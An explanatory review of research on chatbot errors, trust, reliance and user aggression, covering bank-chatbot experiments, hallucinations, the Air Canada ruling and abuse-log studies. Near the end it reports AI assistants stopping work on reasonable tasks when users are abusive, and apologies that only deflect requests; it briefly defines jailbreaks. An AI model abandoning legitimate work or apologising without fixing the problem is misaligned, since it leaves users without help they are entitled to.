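# How chatbot errors and user frustration affect trust and task outcomes

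## Errors, frustration, trust and reliance: what the terms mean and how they are measured

A chatbot is a program that holds conversations in ordinary language. Shops and banks use chatbots to answer customers, and general-purpose ones such as OpenAI's ChatGPT help people write, plan and look things up. All chatbots make mistakes. Research on the effects of these mistakes comes partly from psychology and partly from older engineering work on autopilots and factory controls. It measures how users feel, what they do with the chatbot's answers, and whether the task succeeds. These outcomes do not always change together.

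Suppose a customer has sent back shoes and wants a refund. The shop's chatbot offers a different size. The customer rephrases, and the chatbot sends a tracking link for another order. On the third try, it replies that the money will arrive within ten days but gives no reference number. The customer can try again, give up, or accept an answer that looks doubtful.

The first two replies are *errors*, meaning outputs or actions that are wrong or do not do what the user asked. The user does not have to notice an error for it to count, so the third reply is also an error if its promise of a refund is false. The first two also caused a *conversational breakdown*, a point where the chatbot visibly fails to understand or answer and the exchange cannot continue as intended. *Friction* is a wider term for any event that slows or blocks progress towards the user's goal, whether the chatbot or the user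 caused it. A mistyped order number would count. *Frustration* is the unpleasant feeling that comes when something blocks a goal, though a patient customer may encounter a lot of friction without feeling frustrated.

*Trust* is the customer's belief that the chatbot will do what is needed. *Reliance* is acting on what the chatbot says or does, here by closing the window and waiting for the money. *Calibration* is how well a user's trust or reliance matches the system's real accuracy. One failure of calibration is *overreliance*, accepting the system's output when it is wrong, as when a customer waits for a refund that never comes. The other is *underreliance*, rejecting the output when it is right, as when a customer spends an hour on the phone about a refund that is already on its way. *Dependence* is needing the system to finish the task because there is no good alternative, as when the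 shop has no phone line.

A bank statement that shows whether the refund arrived is *ground-truth feedback*, information from outside the conversation that shows whether the chatbot was right. If the refund is missing, the chatbot may apologise, explain or correct itself. Such attempts to win back trust after an error are called *trust repair*. If the shop's deadline for claims passes in the meantime, the task has reached a *failure state*, meaning that it is lost and the customer cannot continue it. The *stakes*, which some studies call task criticality, are how much harm an error can do and how hard it is to undo. They are low for a shoe purchase and high for a dose of medicine. *Delegation* means giving an AI agent authority to carry out a task, not just advise on it, for example by letting it file the claim and agree to a settlement.

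### How many people use chatbots, and for what

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and roughly a quarter used them daily. About four in ten of all adults used them to search for information, and 38% of employed adults used them for tasks at work. A quarter or less used them for medical advice, and one in ten for emotional support. Most non-users gave possible inaccuracy as a reason for not using chatbots, but the most common major reason was lack of interest. Data on chatbot users therefore leave out some of the people who trust chatbots least.

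OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide, more than 100 million of them paying. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* carried the figures from Bloomberg in December 2026. *What ChatGPT Users Want* summarises a 2025 study in which OpenAI and a Harvard economist used 1.58 million messages. Practical guidance made up 28.3% of use, writing 28.1% and information-seeking 21.3%. The same uses still led in 2026, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, while work with images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages. People who ask for guidance or information usually act on the answer elsewhere after the chat ends, and OpenAI's counts don't cover what they do then.

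### Why trust and reliance come apart

The standard account of how trust differs from reliance predates chatbots. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour. Experience and information shape a person's beliefs, which shape trust, which in turn shapes the intention to rely on the agent. The person then acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Trust therefore guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect the choice.

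People can also use a system they distrust. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science and asked them to compare explanations of electrical engineering from human and AI sources. The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. They used AI heavily because it was private and always available, even though they doubted its accuracy. One called it "terrible at math" but said it was the "only option" at 2 AM. The interviews show how this happens, but eight people's accounts of their own habits cannot establish how common it is. Better accuracy would do little to change the behaviour of a student who uses the chatbot to avoid embarrassment.

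Lowering trust in a chatbot may not lower its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side. Some participants saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and trust in its moral qualities by 0.18. It had no reliable effect on how right people thought they were, or on their willingness to repair the relationship. However, the drop in trust was small, and the results don't rule out a small effect on judgement. Both outcomes were also survey answers, so the study didn't measure whether participants went on to apologise.

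### What each kind of measurement captures

Researchers mostly measure trust by questionnaire. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for generative-AI use, describes a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form that McGrath and colleagues tested on current AI applications. Scores on both changed when experimenters altered how trustworthy a system was, and the short form predicted whether people intended to rely on it. A high score doesn't prove good judgement, because high trust is appropriate only if the system is accurate. People who intend to rely on a system also may not do so. The review treats dependency as separate from trust and reliance, and describes one dependency scale that asks about preoccupation with AI, negative consequences and withdrawal. A customer who relies on a chatbot because there is no phone line to call may have none of these problems.

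Researchers measure reliance by recording what people do with advice. In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. Simple counts of how often people agree with the advice, or switch to it, don't account for whether the advice was correct. Counting only the cases where people end up agreeing with wrong advice is better, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, identifies a flaw in this measure. If the participant and the AI independently make the same mistake, the participant is counted as overreliant without having relied on the advice. One remedy is to look only at cases where the participant's first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right.

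| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect reliance on the AI |

Relative AI reliance is the number of cases in the first row divided by the total of the first two rows. Relative self-reliance is the number in the third row divided by the total of the last two. Someone who switches to good advice in seven cases out of ten, but resists bad advice in only two out of ten, scores 0.7 for AI reliance and 0.2 for self-reliance, a difference that a single accuracy figure would not show.

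For numerical estimates there is a finer measure, weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A person who first guesses 143, is advised that the answer is 163 and settles on 153 has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

All these scores need a first answer for comparison, and the customer in the shoe shop never writes one down. The experiments also differ from ordinary use in other ways. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Many of the tasks had little to do with the participants' expertise, and people with nothing to lose may accept advice that they would check at work.

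Logs of behaviour give more direct evidence of how people rely on a chatbot. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 77 people to take a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. The researchers measured overreliance by how many of those errors remained in the final work, and a browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. People who caught more errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and to edit what they pasted. Those who caught fewer tended to copy whole passages and keep returning to the chatbot's answers. Some of this second group hesitated and asked a follow-up question before accepting the false information, which an outcome score alone would not show. These patterns are correlations, however, and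 the instructions told participants to work with the chatbot, which accounts for some of the reliance.

Studying real conversations avoids artificial tasks, but there is usually no answer key. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that these conversations record what users say next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. A user who stops replying after a wrong answer may have believed it or may have gone to a search engine. Any count of friction in usage logs has the same limitation.

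### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two findings from before modern chatbots became widespread still shape research on the subject, and they seem to contradict each other. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people forecast real outcomes, such as the later success of business students. Participants could tie a cash bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's, usually their own. Before choosing, they saw a series of forecasts and the correct answers for the model, the human, both or neither.

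The model was more accurate throughout. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the student task and 90–97% more in a task about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it. Of those who saw both sets of results, 83% had seen the model beat the human, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in the model, but seeing the human's larger mistakes did not consistently lower confidence in the human. Even participants who were equally confident in both mostly bet on the human, so confidence ratings alone would have predicted their choices poorly.

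Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the reverse preference. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, all received the advice "163 pounds" and then guessed again. Half were told the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. Average weight on advice was 0.45 when the stated source was the algorithm and 0.30 when it was other people. The gap reappeared when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21). It also appeared when they read a description of one person and predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable as a dinner date that person would find a stranger in a photograph (0.38 against 0.26). On average, 119 researchers who tried to predict the attraction result expected algorithm aversion.

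Both results can hold because the experiments tested different conditions. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the 2015 studies, participants who had seen no forecasts also chose the model more often than the human, and aversion appeared after participants saw the model make errors. Appreciation was weaker when people chose between an algorithm and their own judgement, and among professional forecasters, who were less accurate because they neglected the advice. *In Praise of Computation* reports that, across varied settings, people were about equally divided between a human and an algorithm, and many did not change their preference when given further information. Aversion is thus mainly a reaction to errors that people can see. This fits the finding in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues,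 2026) that people learned to discount an always-wrong chatbot only when someone showed them the right answers.

Engineers call overreliance on automation *misuse* and its neglect or underuse *disuse*, following Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse leads to monitoring failures. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Disuse often follows false alarms, because people learn to ignore a device that keeps going off needlessly. Misuse and disuse describe what operators do, whereas aversion and appreciation are preferences. Either preference can be sensible; for example, avoiding a bad algorithm is good calibration.

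### From a blocked goal to anger

Neither pair of terms covers emotion. The oldest relevant theory is the frustration-aggression hypothesis, which John Dollard and four colleagues at Yale published in 1939. They held that frustration always leads to some form of aggression and that all aggression results from frustration. By "frustration" they meant the obstruction itself, which is closer to friction than to a feeling. One of the five, Neal Miller, soon revised the claim to say that a blocked goal prompts several responses, only one of which is aggression. In 1989 Leonard Berkowitz made the feeling part of the explanation, arguing that an obstacle produces aggression to the extent that it is unpleasant. On this view, two wrong replies need not make the customer abusive. That depends on how unpleasant the experience is and on what else the customer can do, such as rephrase or ask for a person.

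Expectation violation helps to explain why the same error bothers one user more than another. Judee Burgoon developed the theory in the 1970s, at first to explain how people react when someone stands too close. When someone behaves unexpectedly, people notice and judge the behaviour as welcome or unwelcome, so a surprise can improve an impression or spoil it. A chatbot's design sets part of what users expect. *How should my chatbot interact?* (Chaves and Gerosa, 2020) reviewed 56 studies and concluded that users may feel frustrated and dissatisfied when a chatbot falls short of the social behaviour they expect, and that making it too humanlike raises those expectations. If that is right, the same wrong reply should annoy a shop's customers more when it comes from a chatbot with a first name and a chatty greeting than when it comes from a plain text box.

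## A customer-service chatbot that fails on purpose: breakdown, emotion and trust

*Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots* (Law, Følstad and van As, 2022) tested whether a first name and a friendly greeting change how people react to a chatbot's failure. The researchers built a customer-service chatbot for a fictional bank, Boost Bank, and made it fail on purpose for some of their 251 participants. One version had a human-looking picture, introduced itself as Robin and said it was "happy to help". The other introduced itself as an automated agent and wrote in short, impersonal sentences.

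All participants did the same three tasks: find the interest rate on a loan, find out how to apply for one, and book an appointment with a bank adviser. Only the chatbot's response to the second task varied. For about a third of the participants, it answered at once. For another third, it failed to understand, asked them to rephrase and then answered. For the rest, it also asked them to rephrase, but then said it could not help. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they could depend on, rely on and count on the chatbot for each task and for customer service in general.

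For the loan application, average trust was 1.40 for Robin and 1.33 for the impersonal version when the chatbot never answered, close to the lowest possible score. When it answered at once, the averages were 5.64 and 4.77. A breakdown that ended in an answer lowered trust far less, to 4.88 and 4.55. Participants trusted Robin slightly more on the first task (5.73 against 5.24), but not significantly more on the other two. The humanlike design also did not change how much trust fell after a failure, so the results don't support the idea that a humanlike chatbot disappoints people more when it fails. However, the ratings measured trust, not annoyance, and a name and picture may raise expectations very little in a six-minute chat.

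The third task went normally for everyone, and people trusted the chatbot for that task about equally whether or not the second task had failed. But their general trust was still lower after an unrepaired breakdown, averaging 3.46 and 3.29, compared with 5.32 and 4.72 when there had been no breakdown.

### Moving the failure around

In that experiment, the breakdown always came second, and participants gave their ratings only at the end. In their next experiment, reported in *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, Følstad, Law and van As (2024) changed the position of the breakdown and took measurements after every task. They also varied task criticality, defining a critical task as one that was risky, complex and in need of personal attention. To choose the tasks, they had 63 people rate 60 banking requests on these qualities, then took three typical requests from the high-scoring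 group and three from the low-scoring group.

The critical tasks were to report a bank card swallowed by a cash machine, ask about an unknown transaction and ask about car insurance for a trip abroad. The less critical tasks were to ask about loan interest rates, how to schedule automatic payments and the cost of changing banks. Each of the 257 participants, all in the UK, did either the three critical tasks or the three less critical ones. The chatbot failed on the first, second or third task, or not at all, which made eight groups.

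The chatbot always failed on the same request, either the unknown transaction or the automatic payments, no matter what the participant typed. A participant who reported a strange payment got the reply "Did you mean: make a transaction?" The chatbot then asked the participant to rephrase the question briefly. After one more attempt, it said it could not help and offered a link to a questionnaire.

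After each task, participants rated their trust in the chatbot for that task, using the same three questions as in 2022. They also rated their emotions before the first task and after each one, on nine-point scales for how pleasant, how excited or calm, and how in control they felt. They then described their mood in a word or phrase. After all three tasks, they rated their overall trust. In the table, the first number in each cell is the average for the critical tasks and the second is for the less critical ones.

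| Where the chatbot failed | Trust for task 1 | Trust for task 2 | Trust for task 3 | Overall trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 5.9 / 5.4 | 4.5 / 5.7 | 5.6 / 5.6 | 5.1 / 5.3 |
| Task 1 | 1.1 / 1.0 | 6.1 / 5.8 | 5.5 / 6.1 | 4.3 / 4.4 |
| Task 2 | 5.8 / 5.5 | 1.0 / 1.1 | 5.0 / 5.9 | 3.8 / 3.9 |
| Task 3 | 5.8 / 5.3 | 5.3 / 5.7 | 1.2 / 1.2 | 3.3 / 3.7 |

Trust for the failed task fell almost to the bottom of the scale no matter when the failure occurred, and trust for the next task was high again. Følstad and colleagues call this a bounce-back effect. The next rating was about a different request, so it doesn't show that people forgave the chatbot. Someone who trusts a chatbot to explain car insurance may still refuse to ask it about an unknown transaction, and nobody in the experiment had to try the failed request again. The results fit the researchers' interpretation that a failure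 mostly reduces trust for the task that failed.

Overall trust did not fully recover. It was lowest when the failure came last, and it stayed below the level of the groups that saw no failure even when two successful tasks followed an early failure. Groups that saw the failure later had a fresher memory of it and had also seen fewer successes since, and the design cannot separate these two explanations. If trust recovers as the memory fades, time alone may repair the damage, but if it recovers through later successes, a customer who closes the window after a breakdown may keep the low opinion.

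### What people felt

People felt worse after a breakdown but soon felt better. In the group whose first task was critical and failed, the average rating for pleasantness went from 6.88 before the experiment to 4.64 after the failure and 7.00 after the next task. Their sense of control fell by two points and also recovered. Excitement barely changed, except among people whose last task was critical and failed. The most common words after a breakdown were "frustrated" and "annoyed". After the next success, some people wrote "relieved" or "reassured", though a few still felt annoyed or apprehensive. One participant was "slightly frustrated but relieved it's only an experiment", so these ratings may not fully apply to a person whose money is missing.

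The researchers expected emotion to help explain trust. After successful tasks, it accounted for 11% to 44% of the differences in trust between people in the groups where they found a link. After failed tasks, it explained none of them. This puzzled the researchers, but it was probably because nearly everyone gave the failed task the lowest trust rating or close to it, which left hardly any variation for emotion to predict.

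### Whether criticality mattered

Criticality did not significantly affect overall trust, how far trust fell after a breakdown, or how emotion changed. Across the 60 requests in the preliminary study, however, people were less willing to use a chatbot for requests they considered riskier (a correlation of −0.77). Higher stakes may therefore discourage people from using a chatbot more than they affect trust in one that has failed.

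The null result after the chat is weak evidence that stakes don't matter. Trust after a failure was already so close to 1 that a critical task could hardly have lowered it further. The unknown transaction was also imaginary, and participants received £3 whatever happened to it. One result suggests that the type of request mattered. In the critical group that saw no failure, trust dipped to 4.5 for the unknown transaction, even though the chatbot handled the request as designed. For a payment out of the account, it promised that a bank employee would get in touch, which participants may not have considered a full answer.

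Participants also had to finish all three tasks. The researchers removed 77 people whose records were incomplete and did not measure whether anyone would use the chatbot again. A real customer can leave after the first useless reply, so the recovery in the table depends on people staying long enough to see the chatbot succeed.

### Does the kind of error matter?

The Boost Bank failures were all of one kind. For *Conversational repair strategies to cope with errors and breakdowns*, Braggaar, Verhagen and colleagues (2023) read 100 conversations between Dutch travellers and a public-transport company's chatbot to see what goes wrong in practice. A breakdown occurred in 69 of them, although the sample excluded people who quit almost immediately. The most common cause identifiable from the messages was too much information. One customer described a friend, an aunt with symptoms and a pending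 test before asking to move a youth ticket to another day. Other messages contained too little information or were badly formed. These categories mostly describe how customers wrote rather than what kinds of wrong answer the chatbot gave.

In a follow-up experiment, 150 people looked at screenshots of invented chats in which the chatbot struggled because a message was too long, too short or outside the chatbot's range. The cause made no significant difference to trust, satisfaction or attitude to the brand, and average trust in the three groups was between 5.22 and 5.34 out of 7. However, every chat ended with the customer's request resolved, so the experiment only tested whether the cause of a breakdown matters when the conversation ends well.

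In *Off the Mark*, Mueller, Kuester and von Janda (2022) did find a difference between technical errors, in which a system fails to carry out a request, and social errors, in which it carries out the request offensively. In four studies, they asked people to imagine using a voice assistant. In the first, 268 people imagined asking it for a joke in front of family and friends. In the minor technical error, the assistant asked for the command three times and then gave up. In the severe one, it did not respond. The minor social error was a joke about blondes, and the severe one was a racist joke.

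People rated the assistant's competence at 3.77 after the minor technical error and 3.46 after the severe one, not a significant difference. They rated it 5.21 after the joke about blondes, not significantly below the 5.52 for an assistant that told a harmless joke. After the racist joke, the rating fell to 3.88. A second study with 339 people found the same pattern. In a third, with 301 people, an assistant that did not react to a request for music lost more trust than one that played a song with explicit lyrics. Trust in the assistant's competence ended at 3.43 when it did not react, 4.50 when it played the explicit song and 5.16 when it played an ordinary one.

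The results of these scenarios and the bank experiments are consistent if people care most about getting what they asked for. The joke about blondes was in poor taste, but the user had asked for a joke and got one. An assistant that goes silent and one that asks three times are equally useless, which would explain why the severity of a technical error made so little difference. But neither error harmed anyone more than the other, so the studies cannot show that severity is unimportant when a chatbot gives the wrong refund deadline or cancels the wrong card.

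A study from August 2026 examined a different problem, wrong answers that look right. Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest and two colleagues published it in the *Journal of Theoretical and Applied Electronic Commerce Research*, and Nordqvist (2026) reports on it in *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust*. The researchers first interviewed 25 consumers who had encountered incorrect AI output while shopping online. They then had 590 people in 15 European countries read about a shopping assistant that gave either an accurate recommendation or an invented one. The average score for violated expectations was 4.48 after the invented recommendation and 2.18 after the accurate one.

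People who felt more let down also reported more checking, a lower opinion of the assistant's competence and a larger change in trust. Those whose trust had changed more were less willing to buy the product or use the assistant again, and more likely to complain about it to others. Once the researchers accounted for the change in trust, the wrong answer had no significant direct link to these intentions. This suggests that errors reduce sales by changing trust, but the researchers randomly assigned only the recommendation and a notice about the system. They measured the later steps by questionnaire, and other differences between people could explain some of the links. The notice, meant to make the system more transparent, did not significantly reduce the sense of violated expectations.

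The result also depends on readers noticing the error. A shopper who believes a made-up figure for headphone battery life won't report a violated expectation until the headphones run out of charge sooner than expected.

### What generative chatbots change

Boost Bank's chatbot matched each message to a prepared request and gave a prepared reply. When it found no good match, the breakdown was obvious. Chatbots built on large language models, which generate their replies word by word, can handle far more ways of asking a question, but they can also produce *hallucinations*, false statements that sound plausible. Replacing a chatbot like Boost Bank's with one of these may reduce visible breakdowns but add errors that customers don't notice.

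When people do notice hallucinations, their trust seems to adjust much as it did at Boost Bank. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, questioned 192 people about their everyday use of LLMs and found that hallucinations did not lead to blanket mistrust. Trust depended on the context, which agrees with the finding that people confine a failure to the task where it happened. However, the study relies on people's own accounts, which can include only the errors they caught.

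Undetected errors can have the opposite effect on confidence. In July 2026, PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* reported five experiments by Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro with 3,132 participants. People answered hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's shirts. With wrong AI advice, they gave the right answer a third as often and were more than twice as confident. A film quiz differs greatly from customer service, but the participants, like a customer asking about an unfamiliar refund policy, could not easily tell from memory whether the answer was right.

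The small effect of Robin's friendliness may not carry over to generative chatbots. Robin had a name and some stock pleasantries, whereas a current chatbot can write a fluent, apparently heartfelt apology. *When customers know it's AI*, a study of how companies respond to service failures, argues that customers judge a chatbot more by human standards the more human it sounds, and that they can feel deceived when they learn that a machine wrote a moving message.

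### A plausible answer at Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

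Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

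The conversation never broke down. Moffatt asked a clear question, got a clear answer and acted on it, learning that it was wrong only when the airline turned down the claim. Moffatt would probably have reported being satisfied in a questionnaire at the end of the chat. The ruling doesn't establish what kind of chatbot was responsible, since Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. The exchange took place before the release of ChatGPT, and a scripted chatbot can mislead people just as well as a generative one if its script is wrong.

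### Customers who cannot reach a person

Moffatt was eventually able to argue with an employee, but the Boost Bank chatbot only said that it could not help. Many customers have the same problem. *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), a report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes bank customers caught in "doom loops" of unhelpful replies with no way to reach a human. The report draws partly on complaints, which show that this happens but not how often.

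Braggaar and colleagues counted 117 repair attempts in the Dutch transport chats. The most common, with 57, was handing the customer over to an employee. They did not analyse what happened after the handover, so we can't tell from the logs how many problems the employees solved. In their experiment, people trusted the chatbot most when it passed the customer to a person (5.57), less when it offered a choice of topics (5.28) and least when it asked the customer to repeat the question (5.02). The difference disappeared when the researchers took age into account. The handover was the favourite of 41% of people, and the choice of topics was the favourite of 42%. Several people said that waiting for an employee was slow, but they preferred one for complicated requests.

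The payments firm Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had lowered quality and that the firm was recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human.

European law now gives customers a right to deal with a person in one sector, financial services. Since 19 June 2026, rules under Directive 2023/2673 have allowed someone buying such a service at a distance through a chatbot or similar online tool to demand human intervention before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The transparency rule in the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, covers a wider range of businesses. As Nordqvist explains, it requires providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. It does not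 require companies to offer a human alternative.

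## Users who insult a failing chatbot, and how the chatbot responds

Some people insult a chatbot when it fails to help them. In an undated Talker Research survey of 2,000 Americans, 7% said they sometimes swear at AI or are abrupt with it. Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023), in *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents*, put the share of users who become aggressive at about 10%. They ran two online experiments to study how errors lead to aggression and whether users are more or less aggressive toward a humanlike chatbot.

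*Stupid computer!* (TU Dresden, 2024) describes two experiments in which participants used either a plain chatbot or a humanlike one, which had a name, a gender and a picture, and answered in a very friendly tone with emojis. In the first, with 175 people, neither version made errors, and the researchers saw no increase in frustration or aggression. In the second, with 201 people, both versions made a series of errors. Frustration with the errors led to aggression, and impulsive people were more likely than others to become aggressive when frustrated.

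Aggression here meant abusive language, such as swearing at the chatbot or insulting it, and the researchers distinguished highly offensive words from milder ones. In an earlier experiment, reported in *You are an Idiot!* (Brendel, Greve and colleagues, 2020), they set out to provoke such language. They asked 169 people to book a tyre change through a chatbot, which first offered an appointment more than a year away, on a Sunday, an hour before midnight. When the user declined, the chatbot asked for a preferred date and rejected that too before offering a suitable time. Participants filled in a questionnaire after the chat.

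In the 2023 results, a humanlike design had two opposite effects on frustration. People who saw the chatbot as more human were more frustrated by its errors, but they were also more satisfied with the service, which reduced frustration. Frustrated people were also less likely to type highly offensive words to a more humanlike chatbot. Similar opposing effects might explain why Law and colleagues found that a human name and picture did not change how much trust fell after a breakdown, although trust and frustration are different.

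The results fit Berkowitz's account of frustration and aggression, and impulsivity helps explain why only some frustrated users become aggressive. But the researchers could not assign people to be frustrated or impulsive, so other differences between participants may account for part of the link with aggression. The comparison between a working chatbot and a faulty one also uses data from two separate experiments. If about 10% of the 201 participants became aggressive, the finding about offensive words is based on about 20 people.

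### Hostility in conversations from 2023

Logs of real conversations cover far more people. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations for hostility towards the chatbot. The conversations took place from April to August 2023 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people test and compare models, and on a related demonstration site. They involve 25 models, all now more than three years old, including GPT-4, the first version of Claude and many small open models.

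The researchers used two detectors. One was a list of text patterns in eight categories, such as insults, threats, profanity and *jailbreaks* (prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules). The other used labels from OpenAI's moderation software for harassment, hate, sexual content and violence. At least one detector flagged 4.96% of users' messages.

Most of these messages were not attacks on the chatbot. An AI judge checked samples and accepted only 30% of the flagged insults and 11.5% of the flagged profanity as genuine. The rest included quotations, fiction and translation requests. The moderation labels mostly flagged requests for offensive content, such as racist jokes. Of the messages flagged only by the harassment and hate labels, 8.1% were aimed at the chatbot.

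After correcting for these mistakes, Zeng and colleagues estimated that 0.90% of messages mistreated the assistant. This figure includes jailbreaks and pressure for sexual content, so the rate of plain insults was lower. But the detectors also missed some hostility, as a check of 29 unflagged messages found four cases. The estimate is compatible with Brendel and colleagues' figure of about 10%, which counts people rather than messages.

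The share of conversations with harassment or hate labels ranged from 0.54% for the first Claude to 7.21% for a small open model called FastChat-T5, about a 13-fold difference. To test whether the models' replies caused this difference, Zeng and colleagues compared each user's first message, which the model could not have influenced, with the messages that followed a reply. The rate in first messages varied about 36-fold between models, or 15-fold after the researchers removed duplicates, while the rate after a reply varied only 6.7-fold. Most of the difference therefore came from who used each model and what they wanted from it. The labels also mainly catch requests for offensive content, so the 13-fold gap is poor evidence of which chatbots make people angry.

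The timing within conversations is more informative about frustration. Jailbreaks and aggressive demands were most common in the first message, as one would expect from people who arrive with a prepared prompt. Insults, threats and profanity became more common later, rising from 0.53% of second messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages in conversations with at least twelve user messages. This looks like growing frustration, but the researchers did not record whether the model had made mistakes, and the profanity detector was often wrong.

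### Does an apology provoke the user?

Users were more often hostile just after the assistant had apologised. The pattern list flagged as hostile 3.16% of messages that followed an apology and 1.66% of other replies to the assistant. After Zeng and colleagues adjusted for whether the assistant had refused or hedged, how long its reply was, and how far the conversation had gone, the odds of a hostile message were still 1.56 times as high after an apology. This ratio fell to 1.25 when they also adjusted for whether the user's previous message had been hostile, so much of the association came from users who were already hostile.

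Zeng and colleagues suggest that models learn to appease users with apologies when they should be fixing the problem. In a small sample of genuine apologies, 57% only deflected the request. An empty apology could annoy someone who has asked for the same thing three times.

But assistants also often apologise when they have made an error. Suppose a user asks for a short program, which crashes. The user politely reports the problem, and the assistant apologises and sends another version, which also crashes. If the user then swears, the second crash may have caused the insult, even though the apology came just before it. The statistical controls cannot rule this out, because none of them measures whether an answer was wrong, and a polite complaint does not count as earlier hostility.

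Two further checks do not solve the problem. The association remained when the researchers left out replies they had identified as refusals, and when they left out every conversation with a jailbreak. This makes it less likely that the result comes only from people angry at being refused, but both sets still contain ordinary errors. The association was even stronger with the moderation labels, with odds 2.19 times as high, but those labels mostly detect requests for offensive content. Some users flagged this way may simply have repeated a request after an assistant apologised for not fulfilling it.

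Comparing whole models gives the opposite result, with users less hostile towards models that apologised more. This is evidence against the idea that an apologetic manner always provokes people, but it is weak, because the more apologetic models were generally better trained and probably frustrated users less. The best test would add an apology to half of a set of otherwise identical replies after the same error, and Zeng and colleagues call for this kind of experiment. For now, the logs do not justify telling chatbots to stop apologising. The researchers' advice to improve the answer before apologising again makes sense whichever explanation is right.

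### Whether the chatbot keeps working

An angry user may still need help with a reasonable task. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the versions of eight AI models available to developers in July 2026. Each conversation began with a harmless request for help with coding, facts, planning or writing. The next four messages escalated from frustration to an insult, then personal abuse, then sustained abuse. The researchers wrote eight such scripts in both English and Chinese and ran each version three times, for a total of 48 abusive conversations per model.

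The researchers divided withdrawal from the task into two types. *Hard disengagement* meant an unconditional statement that the assistant would not continue, with no way to resume, such as "I will leave the conversation here." *Soft withdrawal* meant any other visible step back, such as pausing until the user was ready. Objecting to the insults or offering to continue if they stopped did not count as hard disengagement. They separately recorded whether the assistant offered further help, did any task-related work, or responded to how the user was treating it. The table gives the percentage of replies to the fifth message that showed each behaviour.

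| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Offered further help | Did task-related work | Addressed the user's tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 25 | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31 | 23 | 44 | 25 | 23 |
| Qwen3 Max | 27 | 35 | 50 | 33 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21 | 25 | 52 | 23 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 88 | 100 | 15 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65 | 100 | 17 | 65 |
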